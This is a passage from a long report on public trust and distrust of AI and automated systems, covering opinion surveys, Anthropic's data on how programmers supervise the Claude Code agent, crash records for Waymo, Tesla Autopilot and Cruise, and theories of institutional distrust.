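Deciding first may also give little protection against a system that argues. All the participants in Jones and colleagues' study answered the questions and rated their confidence before they talked to the AI, and it still changed many of their minds. The study had no comparison group that talked to the AI without deciding first, so the effect of deciding first is unknown.

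Berger and colleagues have a person and an AI decide independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree, so the method doesn't rely on one person to judge the AI's advice. If all three are right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the final answer is right 78% of the time, and the second person is needed in 42% of cases. The method improves accuracy less when people and the AI make the same mistakes.

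Of the ways to make doubt more accurate, practice with feedback has the best evidence. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, people could tell a good assistant from a bad one only when they received feedback. Bahner's experiment with silent alarms also suggested that such practice helps. But feedback requires someone to know the right answer, and people often consult an AI because they don't know it.

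Companies may not want to supply feedback either, because telling customers how often a poor product is wrong would lower their opinion of it. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, students received feedback and rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, compared with 4.1 for the always-right one. In the second experiment, without feedback, the ratings were 3.9 and 4.5, a difference that could be due to chance.

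An employer that lacks known answers could plant errors in the work that staff review and tell them which ones they missed. Airports do this when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Planting ten errors a week among 1,000 outputs would take little of the reviewers' time, though someone would have to invent realistic errors and remove any that the reviewers missed. The employer would also need to vary the errors, since Bahner's students improved only at catching the kind they had already seen.

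## What surveys show about distrust, use and checking

Experiments measure how many errors people catch, but they put people in unusual situations and rarely involve more than a few hundred participants. Surveys can reach tens of thousands of people who use or avoid AI in ordinary life, but they rely on people to describe their own behaviour, and some will claim to check more than they do. Surveys can still show whether people who distrust AI say they avoid it or check its output.

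### American opinion in 2026

Roser compared five American surveys from 2026, by Pew Research Center, Gallup, Quinnipiac University, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. In all five, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one, but the margin depended on the question. In June, Pew asked how the growing use of AI in daily life made people feel. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. In March, Quinnipiac found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, 34% expected more good than harm, and only 11% gave neither answer.

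The negative share is almost the same in both polls, but negative views outnumber positive ones by nearly six to one in Pew's poll and by 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. Many people with a mildly positive view probably choose a middle answer when one is offered. Navigator Research asked whether people had a favourable or unfavourable opinion of AI and got an almost even split. Headline figures for how many Americans "distrust AI" may therefore depend as much on the pollster's wording as on public opinion.

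Strong feelings about AI are mostly negative. In October, 17% of Ipsos respondents called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, although people can be somewhat concerned about something they think unlikely. Opinion has also worsened since 2021, when concern outweighed excitement by only about two to one on Pew's question. Pew worded the question a little differently then, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large change.

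Roser included only surveys with probability samples, in which the pollster picks people at random, usually by address or phone number. Many cheaper polls use online panels that anyone can join, and their results can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked a random sample the same question, 3% agreed. Polling more volunteers doesn't fix this, because the sample still includes only people who chose to join.

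### Worried users

Americans' use of AI has grown while their opinion of it has worsened. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026, in which 49% said they used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. The growth was probably larger than these figures show, because Pew asked in 2024 whether people had ever used a chatbot and in 2026 whether they ever use one. Someone who had tried a chatbot once and given up might say yes to the first question and no to the second.

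Pew's 49% is well below the 65% of adults in Rainie and Anderson's poll who had used a large language model in the past week. Some people may use language models without thinking of them as chatbots, since 60% of Pew's respondents read the AI summaries that appear above search results. If Pew's figure is the better one, as few as 1% of adults could be both worried and users, because the 52% who are worried and the 49% who are users add up to only 101%.

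Other answers from the February survey show a larger overlap. Among American adults, 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure and 49% used chatbots. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of adults were in both groups.

Young adults are the clearest example of people who worry about AI and still use it. Among those under 30, 48% thought AI would have a negative effect on society, a larger share than in any older group. Yet 66% of them used chatbots, compared with 23% of people aged 65 and over, according to Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Why don’t people use chatbots?*. Women have a lower opinion of AI than men, but Pew Research Center found that they had caught up with men in overall chatbot use after trailing by 11 percentage points two years earlier. Men were still more likely to use chatbots every day (27% against 20%), so a low opinion of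 AI may affect how often people use chatbots more than whether they use them at all.

People may also judge their own use of AI separately from its effect on society. In the February survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Since 49% of adults used chatbots, about six in ten users said chatbots helped their productivity. Yet 40% of all adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected a positive one. A person who finds a chatbot useful for writing letters can still expect AI to do harm elsewhere, and giving up the chatbot would do little to prevent that harm.

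Distrust of institutions has changed less than use of AI. The share of adults with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 62% in 2024 to 67%, while the share who lacked confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly stayed at 59%. Lack of confidence in government regulation fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans but rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. Between the two surveys, a Republican president replaced a Democratic one. Many people seem to judge the regulator by who is in charge of it, though some may have been reacting to real changes in policy.

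### What people distrust

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger survey that allows comparisons between countries. It covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG paid for the study. KPMG sells advice on AI, so it has an interest in the study's recommendation that organisations invest more in AI governance, though the researchers say they worked independently.

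The respondents came from commercial online panels. The researchers matched them to each country's population by age, gender and region, but didn't draw the kind of random sample Roser required. Of the American respondents, 53% used AI tools at least every few months, whereas Pew found in the summer of 2024 that 33% of Americans had ever used a chatbot. "AI tools" is a wider category than chatbots, but the panel probably also had too many keen users. In India, 87% of respondents had a university degree.

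The study's headline figure of 54% who were wary of trusting AI includes 19% who were neither willing nor unwilling to trust it, so only 35% were unwilling. The 66% who used AI regularly include people who used it every few months, and 38% used it at least weekly.

On average, more people agreed that AI systems produce accurate, useful output (65%) than that they are safe, secure and ethically sound (52%). Trust also depended on the use, with 52% willing to trust AI in healthcare and 42% in decisions about hiring and promotion. In richer countries, 64% had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public interest, and 58% had that much confidence in their government.

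If people worry mainly about safety and ethics, they may rarely check AI output, even when their distrust is well founded. Someone who fears that a company will misuse personal data has more reason to withhold data or support a privacy law than to check a chatbot's answers.

### Why trust is higher in emerging economies

In the 17 surveyed countries that the International Monetary Fund classes as emerging economies, 57% of respondents were willing to trust AI and 80% used it regularly, compared with 39% and 58% in advanced economies. The division is only a rough guide to trust, since 41% trusted AI in Poland, an emerging economy, and more than half did in Norway and Singapore, which are advanced economies.

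People in emerging economies were more likely to report several things that tend to go with trust in AI. Half had some training in it, compared with about a third in advanced economies, and 82% had experienced or observed benefits from it, compared with 65%. They also had more confidence in big technology companies (84% against 64%). They reported harms from AI at about the same rate as people in advanced economies, so their trust doesn't seem to come from having seen fewer of its faults.

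Gillespie and colleagues used a statistical model to see which of these factors best predict trust. Each coefficient is the predicted change in trust, in standard deviations, when that factor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. The coefficient was 0.62 for confidence in institutions and in existing laws, 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for knowledge of AI and only −0.08 for concern about risks. The weak link between concern and trust fits the finding that many people both worry about AI and rely on it.

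The 0.62 explains less than it seems to, because people who are confident that companies and governments will use AI in the public interest already trust AI in one important sense. The model is therefore partly predicting trust from trust. The researchers also suggest that AI offers more to people who have few doctors or little access to good information, which is plausible, but the survey didn't test it. The samples in emerging economies were better educated than the populations, and those in China, Egypt and Nigeria were also more urban. The difference in trust remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education, but no adjustment can show what people who aren't online think.

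### Falling trust and growing use

The same research team had surveyed 17 of these countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. By the second survey, the share of people willing to rely on AI had fallen from 52% to 43%, and the share worried about it had risen from 49% to 62%. Over the same period, the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%.

Gillespie and colleagues think people probably became more careful as they used AI more and ran into its errors. If that were the main reason trust fell, it should have fallen most where use grew most, but the study's workplace figures show nearly the opposite.

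| Country | Employees using AI, 2022 | Employees using AI, 2024 | Trust in AI at work, 2022 (out of 7) | Trust in AI at work, 2024 (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37% | 66% | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Canada | 34% | 58% | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| United Kingdom | 37% | 60% | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Australia | 36% | 59% | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Brazil | 77% | 85% | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| Japan | 49% | 51% | 4.2 | 3.6 |

Across all 17 countries, the correlation between growth in use and change in trust is about 0.75, so trust tended to hold up better where use grew faster. National averages can't rule out that individuals lost trust after seeing errors. But something else, perhaps news coverage or worry about jobs, must have lowered trust in countries such as Japan, where few people started using AI at work. The fall in willingness to rely on AI is also weak evidence about reactions to chatbots, because the comparison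 leaves out generative AI, which the 2022 survey didn't ask about.

### Reasons for not using AI

Half of American adults don't use chatbots, and Pew asked them about five possible reasons. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60% of them, concern about personal information for 54%, and distrust of chatbots' accuracy for 45%. Not knowing how to use a chatbot was a major reason for 29%, and fear of being judged for 3%.

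The 45% amounts to about 23% of all American adults. This is the best available estimate of how many people avoid chatbots largely because they doubt the answers. Some of them might still not start using chatbots if the answers became more reliable, since respondents could name several major reasons and most named a lack of interest. Two-thirds of non-users thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, and 5% thought it was very or extremely likely.

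Distrust was a much less common reason for not using AI in the workplace. In the Melbourne study, 27% of employees never intentionally used AI at work. Of these, 58% said it wasn't helpful or needed for their job, and 12%, or about 3% of all employees, said they didn't trust it. Pew's figure was higher partly because Pew asked about each reason in turn, while the Melbourne team had people choose from a list, and people usually choose fewer reasons that way. In several richer countries, including the United States and Australia, the share citing distrust was somewhat higher, at 15–20%.

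Some people refuse to use AI because they worry that relying on it would harm them, even if it works well. Of the few students in the study who didn't use AI for their courses, 31% thought it would harm their learning. Making AI more accurate wouldn't reassure them, and might make them more tempted to let it do their work.

Employees who trusted AI more used it more often, with a correlation of 0.46. But in a model that also included employees' knowledge of AI, their employer's support for it, and its good and bad effects at work, the coefficient was only 0.05 for trust, compared with 0.46 for knowledge and skill. Trust may have little effect of its own on use, or it may be one of the ways knowledge and support increase use. Either way, distrust seems to cause only a small part of the refusal to use AI at work, and people who refuse AI because they don't need it give its suppliers no reason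 to reduce its errors.

### How many people check

In the Melbourne study, 66% of employees who use AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, including 24% who had done so only rarely and 42% who had done so sometimes or more often. The 56% who said AI had led them to make mistakes at work also include people for whom this was rare. About half of employees said they regularly engaged critically with AI, for example by verifying its output or considering its limits.

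Two companies asked about checking in April 2026, though both have commercial interests. F-Secure (2026), a security software company, found that about a third of chatbot users regularly checked the answers, a third checked only sometimes, and a third rarely or never checked. Almost 90% said that responsibility lay fully or mostly with them rather than the AI, so more than half accepted the responsibility but didn't regularly check.

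In Clear Spark Digital's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* (2026), a press release from a marketing firm, 17% of AI users said they always verified what AI told them. The firm surveyed 2,127 American adults, and 78.5% said they had made a real-life decision based on information from AI. In Pew's survey two months earlier, only 49% used chatbots and 60% read AI search summaries, so the firm's sample probably had too many keen users. Neither company's figures are good enough to show whether checking has become more common since the Melbourne study.

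### Whether distrustful people check more

In the Melbourne study, people with training in AI were almost twice as likely to trust it as people without. Trained employees were also more likely to engage critically with AI most of the time (53%, compared with 40% of untrained employees). This is the reverse of what we would expect if distrust led to checking. The study can't show whether less trusting countries check more, because its country tables cover trust and use but not checking.

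When the researchers compared individuals instead of groups, the relationship changed direction. Among employees with similar knowledge of AI, similar experience of its effects at work and similar support from their employer, those who trusted AI more engaged with it less critically (coefficient −0.24). Employees with more knowledge and skill engaged more critically (0.41). By this model, an employee one standard deviation above average in both trust and knowledge would engage a little more critically than average (0.41 − 0.24 = 0.17). That may be why the trained group both trusts AI more and checks it more.

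The same thing could happen with countries. Suppose that 80% of people in one country trust AI. Half of those who trust it check its output, and 70% of the others do, so 54% of the population checks. In a second country, where people have less training, 30% trust AI. Of those who trust it, 20% check its output, and 40% of the others do, so 34% of the population checks. Distrustful people check more than trusting people in both countries, but more people check in the country with more trust. Someone who saw only the national averages would wrongly conclude that trust makes people careful.

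The −0.24 is the best survey evidence that distrust goes with checking, but it doesn't prove that distrust causes checking. People who check may find errors and then lose trust. The 0.41 for knowledge may be too high, because part of the knowledge score came from people's own ratings of how well they could judge the accuracy of AI's answers. Confident people may rate themselves highly and also say they check a lot, however much they actually check.

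Trained employees were also more likely than untrained ones to report careless or improper use of AI (63% against 46%), even after the researchers adjusted for how often each group used it. This category includes uploading company data to public tools, hiding AI use from colleagues and accepting output without evaluating it. The same person may check an important report thoroughly and paste in a routine email without reading it. A survey question about how often people check in general can't distinguish that sensible habit from checking at random.

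### Whether the distrust is accurate

People who say they distrust AI therefore act on that distrust only some of the time. About a quarter of American adults avoid chatbots and cite doubts about accuracy as a major reason. Many others who worry about AI use it anyway, and perhaps a third of users regularly check what it tells them. More distrustful employees seem to check more than equally knowledgeable colleagues, but the difference is modest.

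Even these figures don't measure how many errors the checking catches. Nearly all the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment could truthfully have reported in a survey that they checked the agent's code, but they missed most of the silent defects.

Opinion surveys also don't show whether people distrust the right things. In the Melbourne study, only 43% of people thought existing laws were adequate to make AI safe, but 83% didn't know of any law or policy on AI in their country. Those who thought the laws inadequate may have been right, but most can't have reached that view by examining them. People in countries covered by the EU's AI Act were no more likely to know of AI laws, or to think existing laws adequate, than people in other advanced economies, although the Act's first obligations hadn't yet taken effect.

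The fall in trust after 2022 is equally hard to judge. Trust fell over those two years even though AI systems became much more capable. People may have trusted AI too much before, or they may have become too suspicious of systems that had improved. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing which systems people had in mind and how often those systems were wrong.

Researchers could test whether people judge an AI system's reliability accurately by asking how often it makes mistakes on a particular task and comparing their answers with its measured error rate. Skitka's experiment allowed that comparison for a cockpit aid, and the students underestimated its reliability. A national survey could do the same for, say, a widely used chatbot's answers to tax questions, but someone would first have to test the chatbot, and the result would go out of date whenever the company changed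 the model.

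## Records from coding agents and self-driving cars

Companies that run AI systems can record what their users do, so their data don't depend on people describing their own behaviour accurately. Anthropic, for example, logs how closely programmers supervise its coding agent. US regulators require the operators of self-driving cars to report their crashes, and these reports also show how often a system failed, which surveys and usage logs don't.

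### How programmers supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people use Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can switch to automatic approval, and they can interrupt the agent at any time.

People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions fully automated approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions.

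Anthropic thinks experienced users supervise agents differently rather than less. New users inspect each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, they do fewer routine checks and target the remaining ones better.

The less flattering explanation is complacency. Users may stop approving each action because the agent is usually right, as people did with the automated aids in laboratory experiments. They may then interrupt more only because an agent working alone gives them more to interrupt. Suppose users at every level of experience interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when approval is automatic. If the share of sessions with automatic approval rose from 20% to 40%, the overall interruption rate would rise from 5% to 9%. The switch to automatic approval could therefore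 produce the whole increase without anyone becoming more watchful.

A gap as wide as 1% to 21% probably has another cause as well. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Publishing separate interruption rates for the two kinds of session would help settle the question.

Many interruptions are also not responses to errors. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by cause. In the largest group (32%), users corrected Claude or gave it missing technical information. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 19% came from users who already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. If experienced users have the same mix of reasons, they interrupt to correct Claude or give it missing information in about 3% of turns.

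### What the logs leave out

The logs cover only people who keep using the product. For example, a group of 1,000 new users might include 200 who always approve automatically and 800 who never do. If 500 of the 800 stop using the agent, the share of remaining users who approve automatically rises from 20% to 40%, although nobody's approval habits have changed. The most experienced users are also unusual. Anthropic's figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February 2026 averaged about five a day.

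Logs also record when a user stepped in but not when they should have. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed most silent defects, and a log would show each miss as a task that went well. Anthropic's figures on its own staff have the same weakness. Between August and December, staff interventions fell from 5.4 per session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. That suggests lighter supervision did no harm, but Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and it could overlook a silent defect as easily as a person.

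People also seem to supervise less where errors are harder to find. Anthropic studied agents that other companies had built on its models and found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. On complex tasks in Claude Code, the agent stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it, so some of the checking didn't depend on anyone's distrust.

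A later Anthropic report covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and reports average use of 20 hours a week. The sample averages fewer than two sessions per person, so it can't show how one person's supervision changes with experience.

Anthropic concluded from its February study that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action an agent takes, because that would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if people can use it with less effort. Its conclusion may still be right, since people can easily click "approve" a hundred times without reading anything. But the study didn't count the errors that got through with or without approval of every action, so it can't show which is safer.

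### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes counts of its cars' crashes alongside estimates for human drivers. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been in about 1,020 crashes that injured someone. Its cars were in about 180, or 82% fewer. They were in about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers.

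Waymo chose the method, though its researchers have published it in peer-reviewed journals. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, applies it to the first 56.7 million miles. The researchers adjusted the human figures upward because about a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police. This adjustment favours Waymo, but it is reasonable, and without it Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark.

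The comparison also leaves out motorways and snow. Its human drivers include drunk and exhausted ones, so a careful driver's record may be closer to Waymo's. Waymo doesn't report a separate result for deaths because even 271 million miles is too few for a reliable one.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an outside research organisation that American insurers fund, also checked Waymo's record in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers took the crash reports that companies had to file with the federal government from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. Its crash rate was only 35% lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco and was 4% higher in Austin,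 though the Austin sample was small.

The researchers could do this only because Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage. Companies have to report crashes but not miles driven, and no other operator publishes its mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates per mile or compare them with Waymo's.

### Tesla drivers who trusted Autopilot too much

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road, so its safety depends on people not trusting it too much. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, investigated it for nearly three years and reviewed 956 crashes, according to Quartz. IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* describes how the agency sorted 467 of them into three groups. In 211, the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less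 hard. In 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autopilot's steering, and in 145 it left the road because the surface was slippery.

NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot had apparently played a part. It blamed a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, and said that Tesla did too little to keep drivers' attention on the road. The findings show that many people relied on Autopilot when they shouldn't have, but not whether it is more dangerous than driving by hand, because the investigators didn't compare crashes to miles driven.

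In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars to change their software. According to NHTSA, Tesla accepted in its recall filing that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient in some circumstances. The regulator then opened a second investigation to determine whether the fix worked, partly because cars that had received it were still crashing.

Widespread fear of self-driving cars did little to prevent these crashes. Automotive Fleet reported that in a 2023 survey by AAA, the American motoring organisation, 68% of drivers said they were afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car, while 22% expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive without supervision. The two groups may have been different people. Someone who is afraid of self-driving cars is less likely to buy a Tesla and turn on Autopilot, so the people who used it, whose caution mattered most, were probably among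 the least cautious drivers.

### How regulators caught Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The department said that Cruise hadn't disclosed the dragging and that it had learned about it from another government agency. Cruise answered that it had shown officials the whole video. Cruise then hired a law firm, which found that connection problems might have kept some officials from seeing all of the video and that Cruise's staff hadn't mentioned the dragging aloud. In 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that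 it had filed a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December.

Before the crash, many people in San Francisco distrusted both Cruise and Waymo. That summer, protesters stopped both companies' cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. They had little evidence to show whether one company was safer than the other. IIHS later counted 50 Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, but it couldn't calculate a crash rate without Cruise's mileage.

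| System | What the driver has to do | Main finding | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Nothing | 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, over 271.3 million miles | Waymo |
| Waymo | Nothing | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, over about 50 million miles | IIHS |
| Tesla Autopilot | Watch the road at all times | 211 crashes that an attentive driver had time to avoid or lessen | NHTSA |
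| Cruise | Nothing | Failed to disclose that its car had dragged a pedestrian; crash rate unknown | State and federal authorities |

### Whether fear followed the evidence

AAA has asked American drivers for years whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. The share who said yes rose from 63% to 73% in 2018, according to Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018), soon after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. It was still 71% a year later, and AAA blamed "high-profile" crashes, as AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey* reported. Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* reports 55% in 2022, 68% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. By January 2025, the share had fallen to 61%, according to F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025).

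Fear jumped to 68% several months before the Cruise crash and didn't rise in the first survey after the crash. The drop from 66% to 61% may be due to chance, since the 2025 survey had only 888 drivers and a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points. So news of a death may well have raised fear in 2018, but the clearest case of a robotaxi company concealing a failure had no visible effect on the survey results.

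AAA's question asks about fully self-driving cars in general and doesn't name a company, so it can't show whether people feel differently about Waymo and Cruise. On the scale engineers use, Autopilot is at Level 2, and Waymo's cars are at Level 4 because they drive themselves only under certain conditions. A car that could drive itself anywhere would be at Level 5, but none exists. People who say they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car may be picturing a Level 5 car, so their fear doesn't show that they are ignoring Waymo's record.

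A second AAA survey series covers each level of automation separately. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers' trust in Level 2 systems to prevent crashes rose over those years, while their trust in Levels 4 and 5 and their comfort with fully automated robotaxis fell. The researchers suggest that people had seen news reports of robotaxis driving past stopped school buses and through police scenes.

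Some households answered in more than one year, so the researchers could compare 316 drivers' answers in 2019–20 with their answers in 2024–25. The share who said they would be most comfortable owning a Level 4 or 5 car fell from 34% to 25%, while the share who chose Level 2 rose from 24% to 32%.

Trust therefore moved towards the systems that drivers are known to misuse and away from the kind with the best published safety record. This is less unreasonable than it sounds, because Level 2 includes many cars besides Teslas, and some research has found that such systems make driving safer. Waymo had driven only about 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024, so over four-fifths of its mileage came later, some of it after the last of these surveys. But people who learned about robotaxis mainly from reports of bad incidents couldn't know how rare those incidents were.

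Riding in a driverless car may change people's minds. Bishop's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports a Pew survey in which 71% of adults said they would be uncomfortable in one. Among the few who had ridden in one, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else. But nervous people are less likely to take a ride, so the gap is larger than the effect of the ride itself.

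### What fear of good cars costs

Distrust causes harm when it keeps people out of cars that crash less often than human drivers do. Based on Waymo's figures, its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. Choosing an average human driver over Waymo for a five-mile trip therefore adds about a 1 in 65,000 chance of an injury crash. That risk is negligible for one trip, but over a billion miles it amounts to around 3,100 more injury crashes.

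It is less clear how much of this harm to Americans is due to fear. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that most people think they drive better than average, and that this illusion is slowing the arrival of cars that could save tens of thousands of lives a year. To save that many lives, driverless cars would have to take over much of the country's driving. Waymo's total mileage so far is less than 0.01% of the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drove in 2022.

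Weak demand may limit the growth of robotaxis later. In January 2025, 53% of drivers told AAA they wouldn't choose to ride in one, according to Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that even in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, only 5% of residents had recently used a driverless taxi, though Waymo doesn't serve the whole county. But Waymo's total mileage grew more than fivefold in the 18 months to June 2026 while most Americans remained uneasy about self-driving cars, so fear can't have slowed its growth much yet.

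The best-known estimate of how delaying automated cars could affect road deaths is a 2017 model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND. Their report, *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, compares three policies, which would allow the cars on sale once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. The model adds up road deaths under each policy in 500 scenarios, which vary in when the cars arrive, how quickly people adopt them and how quickly the cars improve.

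Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that allowing self-driving cars to be sold once they are 10% safer than human drivers, rather than waiting for safer ones, could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. This was the most permissive policy, and it nearly always did best. Waiting did not save more lives in the long run in any scenario, and in the worst case it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Allowing earlier sales saves some lives immediately, and the cars improve sooner because they are already on the road.

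The model leaves out how the public might react to deaths involving early self-driving cars. Suppose human drivers kill 35,000 people a year, roughly the American total in 2015, and self-driving cars that are 10% safer do a fifth of the driving. They would prevent 700 deaths a year but be involved in 6,300. People could hear about every one of those 6,300 deaths in the news without being able to identify anyone the cars had saved.

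If those deaths turned people against the technology, the backlash could lead to more deaths than the early launch prevented. Once cars that are 90% safer do half of all driving, they would prevent 15,750 deaths a year. A backlash that delayed that stage by one year would cancel out 22 years of preventing 700 deaths a year. An early launch that brought that stage forward by a year would have an equally large benefit. The argument therefore depends on whether launching early speeds up the arrival of these safer cars, as Kalra and Groves assume, or provokes a backlash that delays them.

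The record since 2017 partly supports each side. Fear rose after the Uber death but had fallen well below its earlier level by 2022. Cruise closed, yet Waymo kept expanding in the same city. Judging by its record, Waymo launched cars that were more than slightly safer than human drivers, so its growth is weak evidence of how the public would treat a car that was only 10% safer. RAND's result is a strong argument against demanding perfection from a car with Waymo's record, but a weaker one for accepting a car whose maker can't show how often it crashes.

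### Who caught the failures

There is little sign that the public distrusted bad operators more than good ones. Protesters in San Francisco stopped both Waymo and Cruise cars, and fear of self-driving cars in AAA's surveys didn't rise after the Cruise crash. Trust in driver assistance grew while federal investigators were finding that Tesla drivers trusted it too much.

Officials caught the failures at Tesla and Cruise because they had the power to demand crash reports and compare accounts. Public unease may have helped create those powers, but officials could use them even if passengers and drivers suspected nothing. With Claude Code, by contrast, users catch many of the failures themselves, and nobody outside Anthropic can count the ones they miss.

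IIHS concluded that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. Requiring every operator to report its driverless mileage would close one of the main gaps. Researchers could then calculate crash rates for Waymo's rivals, and people who fear self-driving cars could use those rates to judge which companies' cars to fear more.

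## Studies of trust and distrust in public institutions

American regulators could examine Tesla's and Cruise's failures because the companies had to report crashes whether or not anyone suspected wrongdoing. Governments have long applied the same routine suspicion to their own officials, and some theorists think this is a large part of why people can reasonably trust public institutions. Other researchers have studied how accurate people's distrust of institutions is and what they lose by it.

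### Distrust built into institutions

The criminologist John Braithwaite argued in 1998 that if a society builds enough distrust into its institutions, its members can safely trust one another in daily life. One of his examples is the jury, which has twelve members rather than one partly because some jurors may be corrupt. Audits, inspections, appeals and fixed terms of office serve a similar purpose. They apply to all officials, honest or not, so a check doesn't require an accusation.

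The sociologist Piotr Sztompka made a similar argument about democracy, which Laux (2023) summarises and applies to AI in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*. Elections, divided powers and independent courts exist because rulers may abuse their position, and Sztompka thinks citizens can come to trust a government because it has these safeguards. But they don't guarantee trust. In *Worrying about trust*, Sztompka noted that trust in rulers had fallen steadily while democracy was spreading. O'Neill would regret that fall only if the rulers deserved more trust.

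In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), the political theorist Russell Hardin argues that people have good reason to trust someone who has a personal interest in looking after them, usually because that person wants the relationship to last. Most citizens have no such relationship with the officials who decide their cases, and know almost nothing about those officials. Hardin therefore thinks citizens are right to withhold trust from most officials and to rely on limits to official power.

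A simple calculation shows how those limits help. Suppose a person who depends on an official gains 10 if the official is honest and loses 90 if not. Depending on the official makes sense only if the chance of honesty is above 90%. If an appeal can recover 80 of the 90, that threshold drops to 50%, so the person can reasonably depend on an official they know very little about.

### How aviation investigates its failures

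Air travel is the standard example of formal suspicion that supports public confidence. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the air traffic controller's clearance allowed and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning on to TWA's pilots.

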